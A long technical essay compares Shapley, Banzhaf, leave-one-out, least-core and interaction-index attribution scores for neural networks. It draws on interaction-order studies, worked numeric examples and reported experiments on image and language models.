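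Zhang and colleagues replace this condition with two that one can check from the average output with exactly k features visible. The average must rise with k, and the rise must be smooth, with second differences no larger than C/n for some constant C. They report that most inputs to the networks they tested meet both conditions. For the image networks, they checked this with 13 features, the largest number for which they ran every masked input.

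The five-feature model shows what smoothness excludes. Its average output with zero to five features visible is 0, 0.6, 1.4, 2.4, 7.6 and 25. The average rises at every step, but mostly at the last, because the dividend of 20 usually appears only when every feature is visible. After the outputs are divided by 25 to match the condition's scale, the largest second difference is 0.49, so C must be at least 2.4. A small C therefore limits how much of the output can come from groups that include nearly all the features. Unlike the old condition, this one sets no limit on group size, and an experiment can refute it.

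The conditions involve only averages, so they constrain the total effect at each order, within which large positive and negative terms can cancel. Zhang and colleagues account for this with a coefficient that is 1 when terms of the same order do not cancel and 0 when they cancel completely. They measured the coefficient rather than deriving it, and found a mean of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks. Their upper limit on the number of terms is inversely proportional to this coefficient, so the guarantee of sparsity depends partly on these measurements.

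### Low orders transfer best

Zhang and colleagues tested which terms reflect something general about the data by splitting the training images of Tiny-ImageNet in half and training one VGG-16 network on each half. They call a term generalizable if it is large and has the same sign in both networks. Generalizable terms accounted for more than 70% of the total effect of single-feature terms, but 32.75% for six-way terms. Positive terms were generalizable more often than negative ones, at 42.7% against 31.6%.

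Two networks are much more likely to agree by chance at low orders than at high ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two unrelated networks has large terms for eight of the ten single features and for 20 of the 252 possible groups of five. If the groups were chosen at random, about 80% of the first network's large single-feature terms would also be large in the second, but only about 8% of its large five-way terms would be. Requiring the same sign would halve both figures if signs were random. So part of the decline with order would appear even if no term generalized. Agreement on a third of the six-way effect is well above chance if large terms are as rare as in the other experiments, which suggests that some high-order terms are real patterns.

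The same architecture, trained from scratch for 256 epochs (passes through the data), went through two phases. Before overfitting, the middle- and high-order terms weakened and the low-order terms grew. During overfitting, the middle- and high-order terms grew again. After eight epochs, first- and second-order terms accounted for most of the effect.

Separate work suggests the same for early training. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) proposes that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, favours low-degree functions in simple feed-forward networks and in transformers, the design behind language models. A function's degree is the size of the largest group of features in its Fourier decomposition. The paper tested this by withholding some possible inputs from training. The networks tended to learn a low-degree function that fit the training inputs, even when the correct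 function had a higher degree.

The pattern is similar in newer language models. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared models including Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B, GLM-Z1-9B and Phi-4 on financial texts and Wikipedia articles in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*. They looked at which terms two models share when both predict the same next word. There are typically 50 to 150 terms per prompt. The shared terms tend to have low order and to push the prediction in a consistent direction, while the others have higher order and mostly cancel. Lou and colleagues conclude that the unshared terms behave like noise. That would explain all three of their traits, because irregularities specific to one model would have most of their effect in the middle orders, cancel, and not appear in another model.

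In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked how the balance of interaction orders changed as they fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on specialised datasets. For up to about the first 1,000 steps, the models mainly lost higher-order terms, about half of them positive and half negative. After that, new high-order terms appeared, again about half positive and half negative, and they grew along with the gap between training and test error. On this account, a network trained too long on too little data has more high-order interactions than a well-trained one.

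These results are consistent, but they come from overlapping teams at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that use the same method. The language models date from 2025 or earlier and have at most about 14 billion parameters, so the measurements do not cover the leading models of 2026. Zhang, Ren and Lou also acknowledge that AND and OR terms are only one possible way to represent what a network computes.

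### Strong pairs in small and large contexts

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, seems to contradict the view that low orders dominate. It reports that networks have strong low-order and high-order interactions and weak ones in between. This U-shaped pattern appeared in image networks, transformers for images and text, 3D-shape networks and simple networks for tabular data. In the networks followed through training, it was present by the tenth epoch and persisted to the end.

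Their "order" is not the size of a group. It comes from a *Technical Note* (2020), which defined it as the scale of the context in which two features interact. For features i and j and a set S of other visible features, the interaction in that context is

Δ(i, j, S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) + v(S).

The interaction of order m is the average of Δ over all sets S with exactly m members. Deng and colleagues average its absolute value over pairs and inputs, so their curve shows how strongly two features interact when m others are visible.

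Writing the four outputs as sums of dividends shows what this measures. Every group that lacks i or j cancels, so Δ is the sum of the dividends of all groups made up of i, j and any members of S. Take a group that consists of i, j and t further features. Its dividend enters only if S contains all t. Of the C(n − 2, m) possible sets S, C(n − 2 − t, m − t) do, so the dividend enters the average with weight

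C(n − 2 − t, m − t) / C(n − 2, m) = C(m, t) / C(n − 2, t).

With twelve features, the weights are as follows.

| Size of the group | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 8 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (t = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (t = 1) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 5 (t = 3) | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 8 (t = 6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 1 |

The dividend of the pair itself has full weight at every m. A model with only pairwise dividends therefore gives a flat line, and its "high-order interactions" in this sense are as strong as its low-order ones. At m = 10, the dividends of all groups containing i and j have weight 1, so a large value there does not show which group sizes produce it.

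Since the measured curves are not flat, the networks must have some dividends of order three or more, but these need not be large or involve many features. Suppose a pair has a dividend of 1, each three-way group it forms with one of the ten other features has a dividend of −0.2, and all larger groups containing the pair have dividends of 0. The pair's interaction of order m is then 1 − 0.2m, and its absolute value follows a V shape, falling from 1 at m = 0 to 0 at m = 5 and rising back to 1 at m = 10.

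Averaging also produces a dip, even without training. Suppose each of the 4,096 masked outputs were an independent random number. At m = 0 or m = 10 there is only one set S, so nothing averages out. At m = 5 there are 252 sets, and the average of 252 independent values is typically about one sixteenth as large as a single one, which gives a U shape.

Deng and colleagues' explanation relies on the same arithmetic. They assume that the gradient of Δ averages to zero over sets S, and show that the training signal for order m is then proportional to (n − m − 1)/√C(n − 2, m). The signal is weakest at middle orders because they have the most sets. To match the measured curves, they replace n with a much smaller number, arguing that networks learn redundant features. The match is therefore weaker evidence than one obtained with the actual n would be.

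Deng and colleagues also trained networks to use particular orders, by rewarding or penalising the change in output as more of the input becomes visible. On a census dataset, five-layer networks with high orders suppressed correctly classified 42.4% of adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool the network), against 38.2% for normal networks and 7.3% for networks with low orders suppressed. The networks with high orders suppressed also had the smallest gap between training and test error, although accuracy on new data was similar for all the networks. Because training can change how a network's output depends on the amount of visible input, it is risky to treat any distribution of orders as a fixed property of deep networks.

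### Inputs with hundreds of words

The best check from outside the Shanghai group comes from Butler and colleagues at Berkeley, who use Fourier coefficients instead of dividends and work with far more features. They analyse reviews and passages of 256 to 512 words, collections of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images split into 60 to 85 features. Such inputs have too many masked versions to run them all, so their method, ProxySPEX, hides a random half of the features several thousand times, fits decision trees to the outputs and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees.

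Fitted functions with interactions reproduced the models' outputs about 15% to 25% better than functions with only single-feature terms. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full fit on movie reviews and captioned images, so a small number of interactions account for most of what the method can detect.

The coefficients are also hierarchical. Butler and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the group behind each large coefficient and checked whether the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest. It was more than 80% of the time, in 20 samples from the two tasks. Nearly every large coefficient could be reached by adding features one at a time through other large coefficients. These figures come from an earlier search method, SPEX, and do not depend on the trees. The trees suit this structure because a tree finds a large group by splitting on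 its members one after another. They did much worse on artificial functions with large groups and no smaller groups inside them, so the method could miss such interactions if a language model had them.

Random masking is a more serious limitation. When each word is kept with probability one half, all 20 words of a 20-word AND remain only about once in a million masks. Butler and colleagues used at most about 16,000 masks for a 256-word review, so such a term would most likely never be active in their data. It could contribute most of the output on the unaltered review without affecting the measured accuracy. The Fourier evidence therefore shows that these models are approximately low-degree when about half the words are missing, but not how the output changes as the last missing words are restored.

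Small Fourier coefficients can also produce large dividends. A coefficient of 0.01 on a ten-way group adds about 10 to the group's dividend, because converting Fourier coefficients to dividends multiplies it by (−2)^10 = 1,024. A fit that explains 90% of the variance can leave out many such coefficients. The evidence at this scale therefore supports the claim that networks are low-degree in the Fourier sense, but not the claim that they have few high-order dividends.

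### Interactions among the parts of a network

Higher orders appear to be more prominent when the features are components of the network instead of pieces of the input. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) studies residual networks, in which each block adds its result to a running total. The paper measures how the blocks' contributions interact and finds that pretrained ResNets are in a "mid-to-high-order interaction regime", even though data can pass through a residual network along short paths that skip most blocks.

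Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the components that move information between words. Working on three layers (96 heads) at a time, they switched off some of the heads and measured accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. Interactions among heads, especially those in the same layer, accounted for much more of the variance in the last layers than in the first.

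Neither result conflicts with low-order interactions among input features, because the players and the value function are different. A network could detect one word through twenty components acting together, which would be a high-order interaction among the components but a single-feature effect for the input. The reverse is also possible. The evidence about components is the strongest sign of high-order interactions in the recent work, but it applies to scores for components, not to scores for words or image patches.

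### Trees, forests and nearest neighbours

For models of tabular data, Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average order directly. They weight each dividend by its absolute size and take the average number of features in its group:

average degree = the sum of |T| × |m(T)| / the sum of |m(T)|,

with both sums averaged over inputs first. For the five-feature model this is (1 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 4 × 20)/25, or about 3.5. They masked features with the interventional average and compared four kinds of model on four datasets with few features, among them income prediction and German credit data.

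An additive model without interactions has a degree of 1 by construction. The degrees of boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers varied widely. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar known cases, had a very high degree but tended to be less accurate than the additive model. On the more complex datasets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the additive one. So a high average degree does not indicate a better model, and some models had more interaction than good predictions required.

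A high average degree does not mean that a model is hard to describe. An OR of ten features has an average degree of about 5, because it has dividends of every size. Bordt and von Luxburg make the same point about the nearest-neighbour classifier, since one can explain a prediction by showing the similar cases behind it. Errors in the masked outputs also inflate the average degree, and pure noise gives about 5.9 for ten features.

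*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) splits the predictions of models fitted to tabular data into parts that depend on one feature, on two, and so on. The models come from four families, including neural networks and boosted trees. The one-feature and two-feature parts together reached an R² above 0.8 on every dataset. The method measures how predictions vary across the data, without masking individual inputs. Interactions among three or more features could account for the remaining variance, which is less than a fifth.

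### How masking changes the orders

All the results with fixed baselines share another weakness, because the order of an interaction depends on how completely masking removes a feature. Take a product of five factors, each equal to 1 on the actual input and 0 when its feature is truly absent. With a baseline that removes the features completely, the only nonzero dividend is 1, for the group of five. If the baseline only lowers each factor to 0.5, the same function has a dividend of 1/32 for each of the 32 subsets. The average order drops from 5 to 2.5, and the five-way term supplies about 3% of the output.

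Ren and colleagues proved that wrong baselines split one product into many terms, and their proof also gives the orders of those terms. If m′ baselines are wrong for a product over a group of s features, C(m′, k − s + m′) of the terms have order k. The spurious terms all belong to smaller groups than the real one. An analyst who uses wrong baselines can therefore mistake one large interaction for many small ones, and the low orders in the measurements could partly result from the baselines.

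Ren and colleagues learn their baselines by penalising the effect of adding a feature when few others are visible. This effect contains only low-order dividends, and wrong baselines create spurious low-order terms. Searching directly for the simplest set of terms would be ideal, but it would require computing every dividend repeatedly. They apply the penalty to sets of up to 20% of the features for images and up to 50% for tabular data.

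The method recovered about 98% of the baselines on artificial functions where they were known, and between 87% and 92% on a harder published set. On sums and products of features, Shapley scores were correct for every feature with the learned baselines, for 83% of features with a baseline of zero, and for 73% with the average value as the baseline. These tests favour the method in the same way as the comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10 did.

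Learned baselines also bias measurements of interaction order. The penalty suppresses whatever the output gains when few features are visible, so more of the total has to come from larger groups. The same network will tend to look more high-order with these baselines than with ones that leave part of each feature in place. The penalty can also suppress a true single-feature effect, because it does not distinguish true effects from spurious ones. If a word alone raises the score, the baseline that minimises the penalty may keep some of the word's meaning.

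## What one score per feature shows when high-order interactions dominate

An AND of ten features is the extreme case of a high-order model. It outputs 1 when all ten features are visible and 0 on the other 1,023 masked inputs, so its only nonzero dividend has order ten and size 1. The networks measured so far do not look like this, but the example shows clearly how each rule divides a large interaction.

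| Rule | Score of each feature | Sum of the scores | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/10 | 1 | The feature's part in a division of the output |
| Banzhaf | 1/512 | about 0.02 | The average effect of revealing the feature when each other feature has an even chance of being visible |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 10 | The effect of masking the feature when all the others are visible |

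All three scores are correct, and they differ by a factor of up to 512 because they measure different things. Leave-one-out needs the fewest model runs, one on the full input and one more per feature. *AttriBoT* (2024) applies it to language models, where a passage's score is the drop in the log-probability of the model's response when only that passage is removed from the prompt.

None of the three columns of scores is enough by itself to identify the AND. A model that adds 0.1 for each visible feature also has ten Shapley scores of 1/10. Its Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores are 1/10 too, unlike the AND's, so a user who sees all three columns can tell the two models apart.

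### Banzhaf scores as the best additive fit

Suppose we approximate v by a constant plus one fixed number for each visible feature. The numbers that minimize the total squared error over all 2^n masked inputs are the Banzhaf scores. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) traces this result to Hammer and Holzman.

*Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that fitting one number per feature yields the Banzhaf scores. The proof codes each feature as +1/2 when visible and −1/2 when masked. Across all masked inputs, any two features have equal codes exactly half the time, so they are uncorrelated and each feature's number can be fitted separately. That number is the average output with the feature visible minus the average output with it masked, which is the Banzhaf score.

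How good is the fit? A k-way AND is 1 on a fraction 1/2^k of the masked inputs, so its variance is (2^k − 1)/4^k. Each feature contributes a quarter of its squared score to the variance of the fit. The k scores of 1/2^(k−1) therefore contribute k/4^k in total, and the fraction of the variance that the fit explains is

R² = k/(2^k − 1).

| Members of the AND | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
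| R² of the best additive fit | 2/3 | 3/7 | 4/15 | 5/31 | about 1% |

The Banzhaf scores of a ten-way AND are tiny because no additive function fits it well. The best additive fit predicts about 0.01 for the unmasked input, where the output is 1. In the five-feature model, the additive fit explains 40% of the variance and predicts 10.75 for the unmasked input, where the output is 25.

Shapley scores solve the same fitting problem with different constraints and weights, as Charnes and colleagues showed in 1988. The fit must match the output exactly when no features are visible and when all are. Every other set of s visible features out of n has a weight proportional to 1/(C(n, s) · s · (n − s)). With ten features, a set of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a set of five.

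For the ten-way AND, the Shapley fit predicts 0.5 when five features are visible and 0.9 when nine are, but the true output is 0 in both cases. Averaged equally over all masked inputs, its squared error is about 280 times the variance of the output, so its R² is about −280. The Banzhaf fit is nearly right on 1,023 masked inputs but badly wrong on the one the user asked about, where all ten features are visible. The Shapley fit is exact on that input but wrong on most others.

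*Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) shows that every linear rule solves some least-squares problem of this kind. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing the masked inputs on which a simple summary should be accurate.

The fit also explains why large interactions are hard to estimate. Liu and colleagues run the regression on a random sample of masked inputs. With 20 masked inputs per feature on eight tabular datasets, their median squared error was at most 0.12% of the squared size of the true scores, typically a tenth or less of the error of earlier sampling methods. Their error bound loosens as v gets further from additive. A ten-way AND has a nonzero output for only one masked input, and a sample of 20 per feature, or 200 in total, would include it about 18% of the time. Otherwise every estimated score would be zero.

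### The discount applies to each dividend, not to the total

In the vote with a judge, all of the judge's Banzhaf score came from very large groups. High-order groups can also dominate when there are few features. For ten features, the table shows the total one feature would receive from the groups of each order if all 1,023 groups had a dividend of 1.

| Order | Groups that contain the feature | Received under Banzhaf | Received under Shapley |
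|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 36 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 84 | 10.5 | 21 |
| 5 | 126 | 7.9 | 25.2 |
| 6 | 126 | 3.9 | 21 |
| 7 | 84 | 1.3 | 12 |
| 8 | 36 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| All | 512 | 38.4 | 102.3 |

With ten features and equal dividends for every group, groups of three or more supply 86% of a feature's Banzhaf score and 95% of its Shapley score. The average order, weighted by contribution to the score, is four under Banzhaf and about five under Shapley. For n features, these averages are 1 + (n − 1)/3 and about n/2, or 34 and 50 for a hundred features.

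Equal positive dividends are an artificial assumption. The measured networks had only a few dozen sizeable terms, and their positive and negative high-order terms mostly cancelled. If each dividend in the table is instead +1 or −1 at random, the typical size of a feature's score falls to 2.7 under Banzhaf and 4.8 under Shapley. Orders one and two then account for 44% of the variance of the Banzhaf score and 14% of the variance of the Shapley score. How much Banzhaf scores reflect small groups therefore depends on how many large dividends the model has and how much they cancel.

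### Different models with the same scores

Because a linear rule reduces 2^n outputs to n scores, many models share the same scores. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that Shapley scores therefore do not show whether a model consists of single-feature effects or complex interactions, and that a feature can score zero even when it belongs to several interactions of opposite sign.

The five-feature model has Shapley scores of 4 for a, 6 for b and 5 for each of c, d and e. An additive model that sums the scores of the visible features has the same Shapley scores, and both models output 25 on the unmasked input. When only c, d and e are visible, the original model outputs 0 and the additive model outputs 15. Masking b alone lowers the original model's output by 22 and the additive model's by 6.

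The two models in that example have different Banzhaf scores, but other pairs of models have the same scores under every semivalue. Suppose a model rates how well a photograph of a dog with a ball matches a caption, and the features are the words "dog" and "ball" and the two matching parts of the picture. A sound model might have a dividend of 10 for each word paired with the correct part of the picture. A flawed model might have the same two dividends with the words swapped. Each feature belongs to one pair worth 10 in both models, so every semivalue gives it the same score in both. Thies and colleagues use SigLIP-2, a model that rates such matches, to make the general point that single-feature scores leave out the interactions between image and text, which are what a user would most want to see.

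The review "Her acting never fails to impress" shows a milder version. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues report a sentiment score of +0.98 for the sentence and −0.96 when "never" is masked. "Never" and "fails" each have a negative dividend, but their joint dividend is positive, and half of it outweighs either word's negative dividend. Single-feature methods can therefore score both words as positive. Kang and colleagues also found that a short list of dividends was up to twice as faithful to the model as the same number of Shapley or Banzhaf scores.

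### What a difference between Shapley and Banzhaf proves

The two rules treat single features and pairs identically, so for any feature i

Shapley score − Banzhaf score = the sum of (1/|T| − 1/2^(|T|−1)) m(T) over all T of three or more features that contain i.

If the exact Shapley and Banzhaf scores for feature i differ, the feature must belong to at least one group of three or more with a nonzero dividend. Comparing the scores feature by feature can reveal differences that are missed by checking whether the Banzhaf scores add up to the output, because positive and negative differences can cancel in the sum. In the five-feature model, the difference is 2.5 for each of b, c, d and e, the members of the four-way group, and 0 for a.

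The difference also sets a minimum on the combined size of the high-order interactions. The factor in front of m(T) is 1/12 for a group of three and 1/8 for a group of four. It peaks at 11/80 for a group of five and declines for larger groups. A difference of δ therefore requires high-order dividends whose absolute values add up to at least 80/11 times δ, or about 7.3δ. For b this minimum is 18, and the actual total is 20.

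Equal Shapley and Banzhaf scores do not show that a model lacks high-order interactions. The parity of four features has dividends of every order up to four, yet both rules score each feature 0. In terms of Fourier coefficients, a feature's Shapley score minus its Banzhaf score is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over groups T that contain the feature and have odd size three or more. The scores are therefore equal if all the model's nonzero coefficients for groups of three or more features belong to even-sized groups. Estimated scores need even more care because sampling error alone will make them differ.

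*FairFRESH* (2026) gives Shapley and Banzhaf scores for the five components of a household food recommender, where v is the usefulness of the recommendations with some components switched off. The Shapley scores add up to 0.616 and the Banzhaf scores to 0.378, so the components must interact in groups of three or more.

With five players, the Banzhaf weight on any set is at least 5/16 of the Shapley weight. A component whose average marginal contribution is not negative at any set size must therefore have a Banzhaf score of at least 5/16 of its Shapley score. In the same study, the fairness component had a Shapley score of 0.064, which makes this minimum 0.020. Its Banzhaf score was 0.007, so adding fairness must lower the total, on average, for sets of some intermediate size.

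### Single features against interactions in language models

In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues measured how much of language models' behaviour single-feature scores capture. They used DistilBERT, a small classifier, on 160 film reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph. The features were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two datasets.

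Every method used the same number of masked inputs, between about 16,000 and 43,000 depending on the input's length. Kang and colleagues then drew 10,000 new random masks per example and computed R², the fraction of the variance in the model's output that each explanation predicted.

| Task and length | SHAP | Banzhaf | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | −3.94 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
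| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | −17.31 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | −0.23 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | −1.09 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | −0.31 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The Banzhaf column is close to a ceiling for this test, because Banzhaf scores are the best additive fit under random masking. On the short HotpotQA examples, about 60% of the variance therefore can't be explained by adding up one number per sentence. Least-squares fits with extra terms for pairs, trios and groups of four reached 0.63, 0.77 and 0.84, so most of the gain came from small groups. SPEX's advantage was smaller on long inputs, but interactions are harder to find there, so the gap between Banzhaf and SPEX is a lower limit on what the additive fit misses.

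SHAP's negative values do not make its scores useless. The ten-way AND is a simpler case of the same problem, because a fit that must be exact on the full input can be far off on half-masked inputs. Kang and colleagues similarly say that Shapley scores are meant to add up to the unmasked output. Estimation error probably contributes to the worst figures.

The second test, which stays closer to the full input, masks the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. On long inputs, SPEX did better than all the methods that give one score per feature, although it does not optimise for this test.

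A modified trolley problem shows what interactions add to single-word scores. The trolley is heading away from the five people, so nobody needs to pull the lever, yet GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave both occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative four-way interaction between those two occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". These words are typical of the standard puzzle, which Kang and colleagues suspect the model had memorised.

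For Llama-3.2-3B, which got only 11.8% right, the two methods disagreed about the last sentence, which says that pulling the lever may strain the reader. SHAP gave negative scores mainly to "pulling" and "lever" and positive scores to the words around them, whereas SPEX gave many words in the sentence negative effects. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, which supports SPEX, though one example is weak evidence.

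### Comparisons between the rules

Tests that compare the rules tend to favour whichever rule is most similar to the test. *FairFRESH* compares each component's score with the usefulness lost when only that component is removed. The correlation was 0.763 for Shapley and 0.597 for Banzhaf. But that loss is the leave-one-out score, so leave-one-out would have had a perfect correlation. With five components, the loss has a weight of 1/5 in the Shapley score and 1/16 in the Banzhaf score.

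*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses Shapley scores to decide which parts of a language model's prompt to keep, and compares them with leave-one-out scores. Shapley was more accurate and robust, though leave-one-out was a reasonable choice when computing power was limited. Redundancy is one likely reason for the difference. If two passages contain the same fact, leave-one-out scores both at zero, and a pruner might drop both.

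The choice between Shapley and Banzhaf sometimes hardly matters. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) compares rankings from a Shapley-based and a Banzhaf-based score on two datasets. The minimum, mean and maximum rank-biased overlap, a measure of similarity that gives more weight to the top of the list, were all 0.97, so the rankings must have been nearly identical every time. The two scores' average overlaps with ordinary SHAP values were only 0.10 and 0.13. This fits the argument by Il Idrissi and colleagues that the choice of v matters more than the rule for dividing it.

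### Is Banzhaf's discount a fault?

The 1/512 is arguably an accurate measure of a rare effect. Each member of a ten-way AND changes the output when added to only one of the 512 subsets of the other nine features. If ten sensors each worked half the time, independently of one another, an alarm that needed all ten would almost never sound, and repairing one sensor would barely help.

Another reason to discount high-order dividends steeply is that this reduces noise in the scores, because small irregularities in a network's outputs produce large high-order dividends. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that Banzhaf scores are more robust than Shapley scores.

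Banzhaf's discount on high-order interactions can hide a conjunction that decides the output. Suppose a lender's model approves an applicant only if ten conditions hold, and all ten do. Banzhaf scores each condition at about 0.002, even though failing any one would have meant rejection. An eleventh feature that adds 0.01 to the output by itself would rank above all ten.

For explaining one output on one input, the second argument seems stronger. The applicant's ten conditions were all present, and the half-masked applications that make the effect look rare exist only because the method creates them. But Shapley scores don't reveal the interaction either, since ten scores of 0.1 look just like ten small independent effects. Leave-one-out shows that each condition was necessary, but it fails on redundant features. It needs only n + 1 runs of the model, so it is easy to report next to a Banzhaf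 or Shapley score. A large gap between them indicates that the feature's effect depends heavily on which other features are visible.

### The least-core objection to averaging

In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (October 2026) object to any averaging over contexts. They are concerned with the reverse of the AND, a feature that raises the class score when little else is visible but lowers it when everything else is. They call a feature or group of features a contextual distractor if adding it to all the rest of the image lowers the score of the class under study.

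Semivalues can be compared with the least core, another way of dividing the output. Its scores must add up to v(N), and ideally every group of features S would receive at least v(S), the amount it produces without the others. Often no division achieves this, so the least core lets every group fall short by up to ε and uses the smallest ε that works. The rest of the image must therefore receive at least what it produces without the distractor, minus ε. Since the scores add up to v(N), the distractor's score can be at most its leave-one-out effect plus ε. A semivalue, which averages a feature's effect over contexts, has no such limit.

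To test this, they trained image classifiers on dogs, cats and birds, with a red marker on every dog and on 30% of the cats. On the cat images they analysed, the marker raised the cat score when little of the cat was visible and lowered it when most of the cat was visible. The table gives the average score of a marker patch.

| Network | Least core | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.041 | 0.076 | 0.220 |
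| ViT-B/16 | −0.221 | 0.355 | 0.419 |

The same pattern appeared in ordinary photographs. In a picture of a flagpole, adding the flag when the pole was already clear lowered the flagpole score from 9.87 to 7.05. Shapley still gave the flag 3.76, and the least core gave it 1.77. Across 354 such regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16, Shapley gave the region more than the least core did in just over 80% of cases. The least core usually gave more to randomly placed control regions, so Shapley does not simply tend to score all regions higher.

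The experiments show that an average can give a positive score to a feature that hurts the prediction on the actual image. Whether that is an error depends on the question, because the marker does help the network recognise a cat that is mostly hidden. Weighting larger contexts more heavily reduces the discrepancy. When the researchers scored the marker as a single player and raised the chance of seeing each other patch from 0.2 to 0.8, the excess over the least core fell from 0.457 to −0.145 for ResNet-50. But they warn against relying on large contexts alone, since a feature's support in smaller ones may be genuine.

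The least core is less helpful for conjunctions. In a ten-way AND, every division of the output into non-negative scores is stable, including one that gives the whole 1 to a single feature. In the five-feature model, b could receive anything from 0 to 22. The least core therefore needs an extra rule to pick one division. For the photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues choose the division with the smallest sum of squared scores. In the five-feature model, that rule gives every feature 5, so the scores no longer rank the features.

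*Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) uses a different point in the least core, the nucleolus, which makes the worst shortfall as small as possible, then the next worst, and so on. It ranked the features of two tabular models and removed them from the top down. On retail data, the average change in the prediction was 0.412 for the nucleolus, 0.380 for Shapley and 0.325 for a random order. On mobile-phone prices, the nucleolus and SHAP ranked the features identically, so the test could not separate them.

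## Giving the dividends to groups of features instead

A list with one score per feature has no entry for an interaction, so every rule so far has had to split the dividend of 20 among b, c, d and e. An interaction index scores groups of features as well as single features, up to a maximum group size that the analyst picks. With a maximum of two, the five-feature model gets 15 scores, five for the features and ten for the pairs. A model with a hundred features gets 5,050, and adding groups of three raises that to 166,750, so analysts rarely go beyond groups of two or three.

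An index that stops at pairs still has no entry for a four-way dividend, so it must pass that dividend down to smaller groups. Indices differ in how they do this.

### What a pair receives from a larger group

The joint effect Δ(i, j, S) of two features is the sum of the dividends of all groups made up of i, j and any members of S. Taking further differences extends the joint effect to larger groups. In 1999, Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined two indices that average the joint effect over random sets S. Let s be the size of the group receiving the score and t the size of a larger group that contains it.

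The Shapley interaction index treats a group of s features as one player and orders it randomly among the remaining features. The group receives a t-way dividend if it comes after the other t − s features in that interaction, which has probability 1/(t − s + 1). The Banzhaf interaction index includes each feature outside the group independently with probability 1/2, so the group's share of the dividend is 1/2^(t−s). When s = 1, these are the ordinary Shapley and Banzhaf shares.

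Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) proposed a third rule in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. Groups smaller than a maximum size k get only their own dividends, while groups of size k also share the dividends of all larger groups. To set these shares, the index puts the features in a random order, without fusing any, and measures the interaction among a group's members in the presence of the features that precede all of them. A t-way dividend then goes entirely to the k of its members that come last. Each set of k members is equally likely to come last, so its average share is 1/C(t, k).

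All three indices are weighted sums of dividends, so the weights describe them completely. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld give the weights for the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices, and Thies and colleagues give them for the Banzhaf interaction index. When the largest group size is two, a pair receives the following fraction of a t-way dividend.

| Size t | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf interaction | Shapley-Taylor |
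|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/10 |
| 10 | 1/9 | 1/256 | 1/45 |

In the five-feature model, the pair b, c gets 20/3 under the Shapley interaction index, 5 under the Banzhaf interaction index and 10/3 under Shapley-Taylor. The group b, c, d, e contains six pairs, so the Shapley interaction index assigns them a total of 40, although the group's dividend is only 20. In general, the pairs in a group of t features get a total of t/2 times the group's dividend under this index, in addition to the Shapley values of the single features, which already add up to the whole output.

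Dhamdhere and colleagues object to this inflation, and also to how the index treats majority votes. With three voters, each pair has a dividend of 1 and the trio has −2, so each pair's Shapley interaction score is 1 − 1 = 0, which they find strange for a function that depends on voters acting together. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each single voter 0. But the pairs' Shapley interaction score of zero is a correct average, because two supporters reinforce each other when the third voter is against, and either one makes the other redundant when the third is in favour. The Shapley interaction index averages over both situations, while Shapley-Taylor divides up the final result.

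### Correcting the total

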